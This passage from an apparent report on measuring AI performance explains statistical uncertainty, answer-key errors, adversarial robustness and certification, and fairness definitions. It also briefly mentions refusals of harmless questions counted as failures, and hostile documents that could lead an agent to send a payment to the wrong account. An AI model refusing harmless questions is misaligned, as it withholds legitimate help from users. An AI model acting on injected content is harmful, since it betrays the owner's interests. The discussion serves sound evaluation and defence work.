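The formula treats every question as a separate piece of evidence, which is often wrong. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss more than one of them. Suppose the 1,000 questions come in 100 groups of ten, and marks within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error then grows by a factor of

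√(1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) = √2.8 ≈ 1.7

to about 2.1 points, and the margin becomes plus or minus 4.1. The test is only as informative as 357 independent questions would be.

Miller computed both the simple and the correct standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has thousands of questions about a few hundred passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in many languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Miller concludes that the margins of error Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow. The problem may be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones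 are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model, B, scores 82% on the same 1,000 questions. Ignoring the groups, the standard errors are 1.26 points for A and 1.21 for B. If the two models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.26² + 1.21²), or about 1.75 points, and B's 2-point lead would be weak evidence that it is the better model.

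But they answered the same questions. An unusually easy set raises both scores, so part of the luck cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks, question by question.

| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for B's lead | Can the test tell them apart? |
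|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 points | −1.4 to 5.4 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.24 points | −0.4 to 4.4 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.96 points | 0.1 to 3.9 | Yes |

The questions on which the models disagree show why. At a correlation of 0.5, B alone is right on about 87 questions and A alone on about 67. At 0.7, the counts are about 56 and 36. B leads by 20 either way, but a lead of 20 is stronger evidence of a real difference among 92 disagreements than among 154. McNemar's test compares two models using these counts.

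Readers therefore can't tell from "80%" and "82%" alone whether B is better. Developers would also have to publish the correlation or the question-by-question results. Even in the favourable case, the interval includes zero again if the questions come in groups of ten and the differences between the models' marks have a correlation of just 0.02 within a group.

Leaderboards make many such comparisons at once. Six models form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one falsely "significant" difference would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. B's lead, which would arise by chance about 4% of the time at a correlation of 0.7, would not pass. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends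 Miller's method to any number of models and tries it on six models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. In that trial, claims that one model in a pair was better than the other held up only after accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

### A fixed test, or the questions it stands for

This section has so far treated the 1,000 questions as a sample from a larger supply. A tester might instead care only about these 1,000, for instance because they are all the queries that a help desk receives. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the larger supply "generalized accuracy". These are different measurands, so the estimate may be 80% for both, but the uncertainty differs.

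Suppose the model always gets 600 of the questions right and gets each of the other 400 right half the time. Its marks have a variance of 0.06 between questions and 0.10 within them, adding up to the 0.16 in the first formula. Only the variation within questions matters for benchmark accuracy, so its standard error is √(0.10/1,000), or 1.0 point, against 1.3 for generalized accuracy. Asking every question ten times and averaging the results reduces these standard errors to 0.3 and 0.8 points. With more repeats, the standard error for benchmark accuracy approaches zero, but the one for generalized accuracy never falls below 0.77 because repetition adds no new questions.

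Some testers turn down a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, to remove the variation within questions. Miller advises against this. In the example, the model would get each of the 400 uncertain questions either always right or always wrong. If it always got half of them right, the standard error of generalized accuracy would stay at 1.3 points however often the tester repeated the test. Lowering the temperature can also change the score.

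AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that a given AI system answers a given question correctly. Each system has an ability, and the difficulties follow a bell curve around zero. A system that gets a question of average difficulty right 80% of the time has an ability of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and on a question one unit harder its chance falls to about 60%. Fitting the model to all the answers yields the abilities, the difficulties and their spread. Averaging p over that spread then gives the generalized accuracy.

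Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 large language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the results, shows that every method gave similar accuracy estimates but different margins. The usual formula's margins were too wide for benchmark accuracy. They were valid for generalized accuracy, but wider than the mixed model's. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim that its model beat another on GPQA-Diamond, even if nobody could be confident that it would do so on similar questions.

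The fitted model also provides information that isn't visible in an average. The AI models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. Their results on each question were more consistent in the table task than in the argument task, but varied more from one question to the next. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned to a question was only weakly related to how hard it was for the AI models.

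The narrower margins depend on the extra assumptions, and a tester can check some of these against the data. It is harder to check whether the questions represent the wider population. Nobody drew GPQA-Diamond at random from a list of all science questions, so "similar questions" has no precise definition.

### Unequal classes and unequal costs

An accuracy figure can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. The main documentary standard on this is ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), known as TS 4213, which covers systems that sort items into classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). An annex works through the following results for a system with three classes.

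| | Truly A | Truly B | Truly C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answered A | 400 | 150 | 14 |
| System answered B | 23 | 3,800 | 144 |
| System answered C | 13 | 355 | 65 |

The system classifies 4,265 of 4,964 items correctly, an accuracy of 85.9%. But 4,305 of the items belong to class B, so a program that answered "B" every time would score 86.7%. For this reason, TS 4213 advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and suggests using trivial programs like this one as baselines.

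Recall and precision show how poorly the system handles class C. Recall, the share of a class's true members that the system finds, is 92% for A, 88% for B and 29% for C. Precision, the share of the system's answers for a class that are correct, is 15% for C. Macro-averaged recall, which gives each class equal weight whatever its size, is 70% for the system and 33% for the program that always answers "B".

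For uses in which one kind of mistake costs more than another, such as cancer screening, TS 4213 offers the F-beta score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. Suppose one screening system has a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, and another has the reverse. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, the second scores higher, 0.82 to 0.64, and with β = 0.5 the two scores are swapped. Choosing β is a value judgement, like choosing the weights in an overall score. If a hospital can put a cost on each kind of mistake, it can compare the systems more directly by their total costs.

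Many systems produce a probability, and the user chooses the threshold above which to act on it. Testers often summarise performance across all thresholds with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that set off an alarm. The curve can make a system that looks for something rare seem better than it is. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and the system finds 90 of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It also raises 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. TS 4213 recommends a curve of precision against recall when the classes are this unbalanced.

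### What ISO/IEC's specification requires

Besides defining metrics, TS 4213 sets conditions for a fair test. Competing models must be tested on the same data, which must not overlap with the training data, and developers must not use the test data to tune a model. A program meant to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers may learn to recognise individual voices, so no speaker should appear in both training and test data. If all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures blurred, a program can score well by detecting the blur, without learning to recognise either animal.

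The specification is more permissive about uncertainty. It describes McNemar's test, the Bonferroni correction and several alternatives without saying which test is best, and calls for testers to report which they used or state that they used none. Its reporting list also includes the source and size of the data, the hardware and software, and the reliability of the ground truth, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

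ISO/IEC marked TS 4213 for revision in May 2024. The replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), became a registered draft on 29 May 2026 and went to ISO's members for enquiry. It adds systems that predict numbers, group similar items or recommend products. It does not cover free-form writing, so much of what chatbots do will remain outside it. The ban on overlap between training and test data is also hard to check for large language models, because outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on.

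### Wrong answer keys

A tester can follow all these rules and still use a faulty answer key. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 84%, but 5% of the key's answers are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one. The model will then score about 80%. This error of about 4 points is larger than the margin of 2.5 points, and adding more questions would not reduce it.

Errors in the answer key are a bigger problem for better models. If a model is truly right half the time, about 5% of its answers marked wrong are in fact right, compared with about 71% if it is right 98% of the time.

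Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *TheoPhysEval*, which used 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied a solution to each problem, usually a number that was hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. No other system solved the remaining problem either, and its solution involves some play on the wording. Chandra and colleagues also found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so they changed the answer key to accept the conventions the systems had used.

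The scores are uncertain because the test has few questions and each system ran only once. The simple formula gives Astra 98% plus or minus 3.9 points, which is unsuitable because the range extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples and extreme scores, runs from about 90% to just under 100%. Astra solved all 46 problems that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved, plus three that Opus missed. If the two systems were equally good, all three disagreements would still favor the same system a quarter of the time.

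A larger audit suggests that bad answer keys and bad grading are common in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks had counted as wrong. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the physicists blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. In a rope problem from one of these benchmarks, PHYBench, the key gave the tension as √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, but the grading program compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, moving it from last to first among three models.

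The corrected scores need some caution, because an audit limited to questions a model failed can hardly lower its score. On four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and dropped the flawed ones. On one of the four, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the set shrank from 202 questions to 116 and the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. Removing 86 questions that the model always failed would be enough to explain a rise that large, so the result depends heavily on whether the physicists were right to remove them.

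The evidence from CritPt, a set of research-level problems, is stronger. Before changing any question, Ansari and colleagues worked out their own answers to 56 of its 70 problems, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% when graded against those answers. The published score for all 70 was 32%. Even if the model had failed all 14 remaining problems, it would have scored 66% on the full set.

Physicists can usually settle a disputed answer by redoing the calculation, but in medicine the answer key is often the opinion of whoever labelled the data. TS 4213 suggests measuring how well labellers agree with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. Suppose two radiologists each call 90% of scans healthy and agree on 90% of scans. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that copied the second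 radiologist exactly would score 90% against the first one's labels, and the score would not show which radiologist was right about the other 10% of scans.

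## Robustness: performance under changed and hostile inputs

When a model scores 90% on a set of hospital scans, the score applies to scans like those. The model may do worse at another hospital where an older scanner produces blurrier images. This is a question of robustness, a word people use for at least three different measurands.

One kind of robustness is stability under natural changes, such as blur, fog or a new camera. These changes aren't chosen to make the model fail, so testers usually report average performance. Another is stability under rephrasing and repetition. A customer who asks a chatbot the same question twice, or in slightly different words, expects a correct answer both times, so testers count how often every answer is correct. The last is resistance to an adversary, who searches for changes that make the model fail, so testers try to measure worst-case performance.

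Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely on the same test results. Suppose a tester makes ten altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs. Model A classifies nine of the ten correctly for every photograph, while Model B classifies all ten correctly for 900 photographs and none for the other 100. Both have an average accuracy of 90%. But an adversary who can choose among the ten versions can make A fail on every photograph and B on only 100, so worst-case accuracy is 0% for A and 90% for B.

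### Natural change

Testers often measure an image classifier's stability under natural change by testing it on artificially corrupted photographs, for example blurred ones. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) scores a model by its accuracy on such images, averaged over the types and severities of corruption.

Average accuracy depends on how often each corruption occurs in the test, which may not match how often users meet it. Suppose a model reads 60% of foggy road signs and 90% of blurred ones. If the test weights the two equally, the model's average is 75%. If a delivery company's cameras record nine blurred signs for every foggy one, its average for that company is 87%. The tester can calculate the standard error as for any other accuracy measurement, treating the corrupted copies of one photograph as a group.

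### The worst change of a given size

The adversarial case needs a new definition. Researchers discovered in the early 2010s that someone can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, and a classifier will still get it wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under the worst change of at most a given size. If f is the classifier, x an input, y its correct class and ε the permitted size, an input counts as a success only if

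f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε

Testers choose ε small enough that the right answer stays the same. The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

The size of a change has several definitions. The most common, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value in the image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets the adversary move every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The other common definition, ℓ₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a usual limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Changing all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7, which exceeds the ℓ₂ limit. However, the ℓ₂ limit lets the adversary change a single value by 127 steps, which the ℓ∞ limit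 forbids. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without both the definition of size and the limit.

Some related metrics are less well defined. NIST's online catalogue of metrics, the Metrology Center, includes the change in accuracy between clean and adversarial inputs. By that metric, a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 75% under attack looks worse than one that falls from 80% to 70%, although the first model is more accurate in both conditions. The catalogue also defines the attack success rate as the percentage of adversarial inputs that the model misclassifies. This definition fits whether testers attack every image or only the images that the model classified correctly to begin with. The rates for the two models are 25% and 30% under the first procedure but 21% and 12.5% under the second, which reverses their order.

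### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, and calculating robust accuracy exactly is computationally intractable in general. Testers therefore attack the model by searching for a permitted change that makes it fail. A successful search shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a harmful change may still exist if the search fails. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly and the attack succeeds on 300 of those 900. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%. Further attacks might lower this upper limit, for example to 50%, but they cannot raise it.

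Some methods set a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no permitted change to a particular image will alter the model's answer. Practical methods are conservative, so they sometimes fail to certify an image even when no harmful change exists. If testers can certify correct answers for 400 of the 1,000 images, robust accuracy is at least 40%. The better attack gives the upper bound, so the true value is between 40% and 50%.

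Only better attacks or better proofs can narrow this range, whereas testing more images narrows a confidence interval. Most published figures come from attacks alone, so they are upper bounds on the true value. Croce and colleagues publish only these upper bounds, which they consider much closer to the truth than the lower bounds that proofs usually give.

### Randomised smoothing

One way of obtaining a proof works for classifiers of any size and design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier on top of an existing one. They add random noise to the image many times, run the existing classifier on each noisy copy and take the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class has a probability of at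 most p_B, the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier can't change under any alteration with an ℓ₂ size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to

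R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With a noise level of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. An adversary limited to that radius could change one colour value by about 163 steps, or a hundred values by about 16 steps each.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with what the tester knows. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the existing classifier gives the top class on at least 90% of the cloud. When the adversary alters the image, the cloud moves. The most damage occurs if the boundary between the classes is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it. In that case, a move of size d reduces the top class's probability to

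Φ(1.28 − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A move of 0.3 reduces it from 90% to about 75%, and the answer stays the same. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and the answer could change. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from the probabilities alone, although a particular classifier may well withstand more.

A tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 920 of 1,000 noisy copies give the top class, the estimate is 92%, but the tester needs a value that the true probability is unlikely to fall below. With 99% confidence, that value is about 90%. The certificate of 0.64 then has a 1% risk of error, which more samples can reduce. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the tester could be 99% confident only that the probability was above about 99.5%, which gives a radius of 1.3. Like the weighing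 of a metal cylinder, this test has a stated measurand, a proven method and a calculated uncertainty, and few AI tests have all three.

The drawback is lower accuracy, because the classifier has to work with noisy images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported results for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, that show how quickly accuracy falls.

| ℓ₂ size of the change | Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
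|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier. If a company certifies that version but sells the original to save computing time, the certificate does not apply to the product it sells.

### How published defences failed

Before there were standard attacks, researchers chose which attacks to test their own defences against, and they often greatly overestimated robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one leading conference that had no proofs of robustness but were claimed to withstand an adversary with full knowledge of the model. Six failed completely and one partially under the limits their developers had set for attacks, with accuracy falling to 0% for several.

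All seven defences had made the measurement fail without making the model much safer. Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change an image so that the model's error grows fastest. These defences disrupted the gradient, sometimes by accident, so the usual attacks failed and the defences appeared to work. Changes that caused errors still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by other means.

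They also listed signs of a faulty test, such as an attack that uses full knowledge of the model doing worse than one that doesn't, or an attack succeeding no more often when larger changes are allowed. The most useful check is to remove the limit on the size of the changes. An adversary who can replace the whole image can always make the classifier wrong, so robust accuracy should be 0%, and a test that reports 20% is faulty. This gives testers a case with a known true value, which AI metrology usually lacks, and they can use it as a laboratory uses a reference material. It can't prove that the attack is strong enough at a limit of 8/255, though, just as checking that a balance reads zero when empty doesn't show that it weighs a kilogram correctly.

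Two years later, many researchers were using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence under test, but they still overestimated robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen recently published defences, even though the developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and have to tailor them to each defence. This makes the tests hard to standardise, because the result depends on the tester's skill.

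### Standard attacks and a public leaderboard

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) took the opposite approach and standardized the method. Its suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Three use full knowledge of the model, and the fourth uses only its outputs, so it still works when the gradient is useless. The tester has no settings to adjust, so can't weaken the attack by choosing them badly. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%.

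RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, made such results comparable. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, with the same data and limits for every model in a category. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and publish both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, AutoAttack gave 66.58% and the lowest known value was 66.56%. The two figures agree closely, but the model's own developers supplied the second, using a method partly based on AutoAttack.

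The leaderboard is reliable partly because it accepts only classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal search process. Tests using standard attacks often overestimate the robustness of other classifiers. The restriction excludes smoothed classifiers, which are random by design, so a buyer can't use the leaderboard to compare them with the models it lists.

RobustBench has changed less in recent years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench's four adversarial categories contained 186 models in July 2026, and that the newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit had 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. After a decade of research on small photographs in ten classes, an adversary could still defeat the best model on about a quarter of the images without visibly changing them.

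Bunzel mainly examines how much that robustness reduces ordinary accuracy. Papers on defences usually report a model's ordinary accuracy but rarely include the accuracy of a model without the defence. He compared each robust model with the best ordinary model for the same data and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

| Category | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design |
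|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The comparison with a similar design gives a better estimate of how much performance models lose by being made robust, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs. The comparison is only approximate for about half the models, since Bunzel could not always find a published result for exactly the same design.

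Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model is right 99.5% of the time on normal images and never under attack, and the buyer's alternative is the most robust model. If a share q of the images comes from attackers, the two models are equally accurate when

99.5 × (1 − q) = 93.6 × (1 − q) + 75.28 × q

which gives a q of about 7%. Below that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. A buyer who loses far more from a successful attack than from an honest error would choose the robust model at a much lower q.

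*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection, that the usual limit of 8/255 is unrealistically generous to the attacker because simple programs detect the altered images almost perfectly and a real system could reject them. This is fair if the buyer's system includes a detector, because the relevant measurand is then the robustness of the classifier and detector together. But a real attacker would try to evade the detector, which AutoAttack does not do, and one of the seven methods that Athalye and colleagues defeated was a way of detecting altered images. The objection therefore supports testing whole systems with attacks that take the detector into account, but it is only weak evidence that detectors solve the problem.

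### Asking a language model sixteen times

A more everyday concern for chatbot users is whether a model that answers correctly once will do so again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this on 18 models with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or visual details but should be equally difficult.

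Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Multiplying this chance across a family's four questions gives the chance that all sixteen answers are right. Suppose a model makes one mistake in the 24 answers for a family. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. But for the question with the mistake, the chance of four right answers is 5/15, so the family's score is only 33%.

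The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required all sixteen answers to be right. The stricter measure also separates models that score similarly on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points over sixteen tries.

These lower scores combine two kinds of failure: a model can get a question wrong on only some tries, or on every try. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to each, averaged over the models. Almost all of Astra's failures were of the second kind. It got all four tries right on 97.5% of questions and at least one right on 97.9%, so a user would learn very little by repeating a question. A user would learn more by repeating questions to GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model, for which the figures were 61%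 and 85%. Reporting the two kinds of failure separately would be more useful than reporting the combined score, because a user can catch inconsistent answers by asking again.

Stability under rephrasing is harder to isolate, because a variant may also be a harder question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Human reviewers had checked that the logic was the same in all four, so the most likely explanation is that the picture or wording in that variant is harder for models to process. A tester who treats the four questions as interchangeable therefore measures difficulty as well as stability. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers in the study, and small changes to a picture can greatly affect how well models perceive it.

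Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants on which at least one model from an earlier group had failed, so the exam concentrates on weak points and the 86% does not predict everyday performance. The figure also does not show that models are less consistent than people, because no one asked people the same question sixteen times. Four people answered each original question once, without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions kept for the exam. At that rate, sixteen independent answers would all be right only about 21% of the time, although one person's answers would hardly be independent.

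How refusals are scored also affects the result. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, on the grounds that a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions. If refusals and technical failures counted as successes, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Either rule is defensible for some purpose, but two laboratories that chose different rules would report scores more than four points apart for the same answers.

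### Attackers who adapt

Developers of language models also test them against deliberate misuse, often with a fixed collection of hostile inputs. NIST warned in its March 2026 slides that security benchmarks often overestimate how robust models are against attackers who adapt. Researchers working on image models had already learned this when their defences failed. A fixed collection gives only an upper bound on robustness, and the bound gets looser as developers train their models to resist those particular inputs.

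NIST's alternative, the system that evolves new attacks, measures the effort needed to exploit a model. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding against model A and a 0.1% chance against model B. If testers make 100 attempts on each, there is about a one in three chance that neither fails, in which case both would pass a pass-or-fail robustness test. Measuring effort distinguishes them, because A fails after 100 attempts on average and B after 1,000. Attempts, hours and dollars are on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that B takes ten times as much effort to break.

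Like every figure that comes from an attack, effort depends on the attacker's method, and a better search could break model B in 50 attempts. NIST reports that its system found strong attacks against leading models, and that Chinese models were considerably more vulnerable than American ones. This comparison is informative if the search suited both groups equally well, but a method refined mainly on one group's models would tend to exaggerate that group's weakness. A result should therefore state the search method, the budget and the date. If the testers run out of money before the model fails, they can report only that breaking it takes more than they spent.

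The date of a robustness test matters because attackers keep learning after it. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system of mathematics can prove, and the NIST proof extends their logic to AI. Continuous updating means that a robustness figure needs an expiry date, or at least a schedule for repeating the test.

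### Standards for methods and terms

Documentary standards so far cover parts of this work. ISO/IEC's 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. ISO/IEC later began work on Part 3, on statistical methods. The series suits a classifier with a clear right answer better than a chatbot, for which testers first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

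As part of its work on terminology, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways of mitigating them on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Maia Hamin and four co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute wrote the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). It builds on an earlier NIST series, whose previous edition dates from March 2025 according to the OECD (2026).

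The taxonomy classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage in a system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It defines terms but does not specify which tests to use. Shared terms would still help the bank choosing between two credit-scoring models. If both vendors had to describe the attacker's knowledge and capabilities in the same terms, the bank would at least see that one had tested against random typing errors and the other against a well-informed attacker.

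### Changes that have no size

Robust accuracy is well defined because the permitted changes are simple. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees can change many colour values by far more than 8 steps, though a person would hardly notice. A sticker on a road sign completely changes a small part of the image. Both changes fall outside the usual limits, so a model can have high robust accuracy and still fail on them. Researchers have proposed other definitions of the size of a change that allow for movement or changes in colour, but each adds another measurand, and none covers everything an adversary might do.

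The definition is hard to apply to text because it assumes that changes below a certain size leave the right answer the same. Adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, while rewording the whole question may leave it unchanged. Counting altered letters or words therefore doesn't separate harmless changes from meaningful ones, and someone has to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, as the reviewers of Humanity's First Exam did.

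An attacker who targets an agent has even more freedom, because the agent reads documents and web pages that other people control. The owner wants to know whether anything in them could make the agent do harm, such as sending a payment to the wrong account. Testers can count how many attempts it took to cause such a payment in a trial, but they can't calculate a worst case because they have no agreed way to define the full range of documents the agent might encounter.

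## Bias: differences between groups and the choice among definitions

Bias has several exact definitions, and a system usually can't be unbiased under all of them at once. Suppose a court uses a tool that labels defendants high-risk if it predicts that they will reoffend. One critic calls the tool biased because it labels a larger share of one group high-risk, and another because it makes more mistakes about that group. These are different measures, so the tool may pass one test and fail the other.

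### Three definitions

Let A be a person's group, Y the outcome (1 if the person reoffends) and Ŷ the tool's label (1 for high-risk). Demographic parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group high-risk, whatever its members go on to do:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalised odds requires equal error rates. The tool must label the same share of each group's reoffenders high-risk, and also the same share of each group's non-reoffenders:

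P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1

Calibration applies to tools that produce a score S. People with the same score must be equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s

A court often cares only whether a score is above some cutoff. For this case, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a fourth definition, predictive parity, which requires the high-risk label to have the same precision (the share of people given the label who reoffend) in each group. Calibration guarantees predictive parity if the tool has only two possible scores, but not if it has more, because one group's members above the cutoff may score higher than another's.

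### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose the tool has 80% precision and a 20% miss rate in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
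| Share of the group labelled high-risk | 50% | 20% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity, but someone in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as someone like that in group B. It therefore fails equalised odds, and it fails demographic parity as well. Chouldechova expresses the relation as an identity, in which p is the share of the group that reoffends:

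false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

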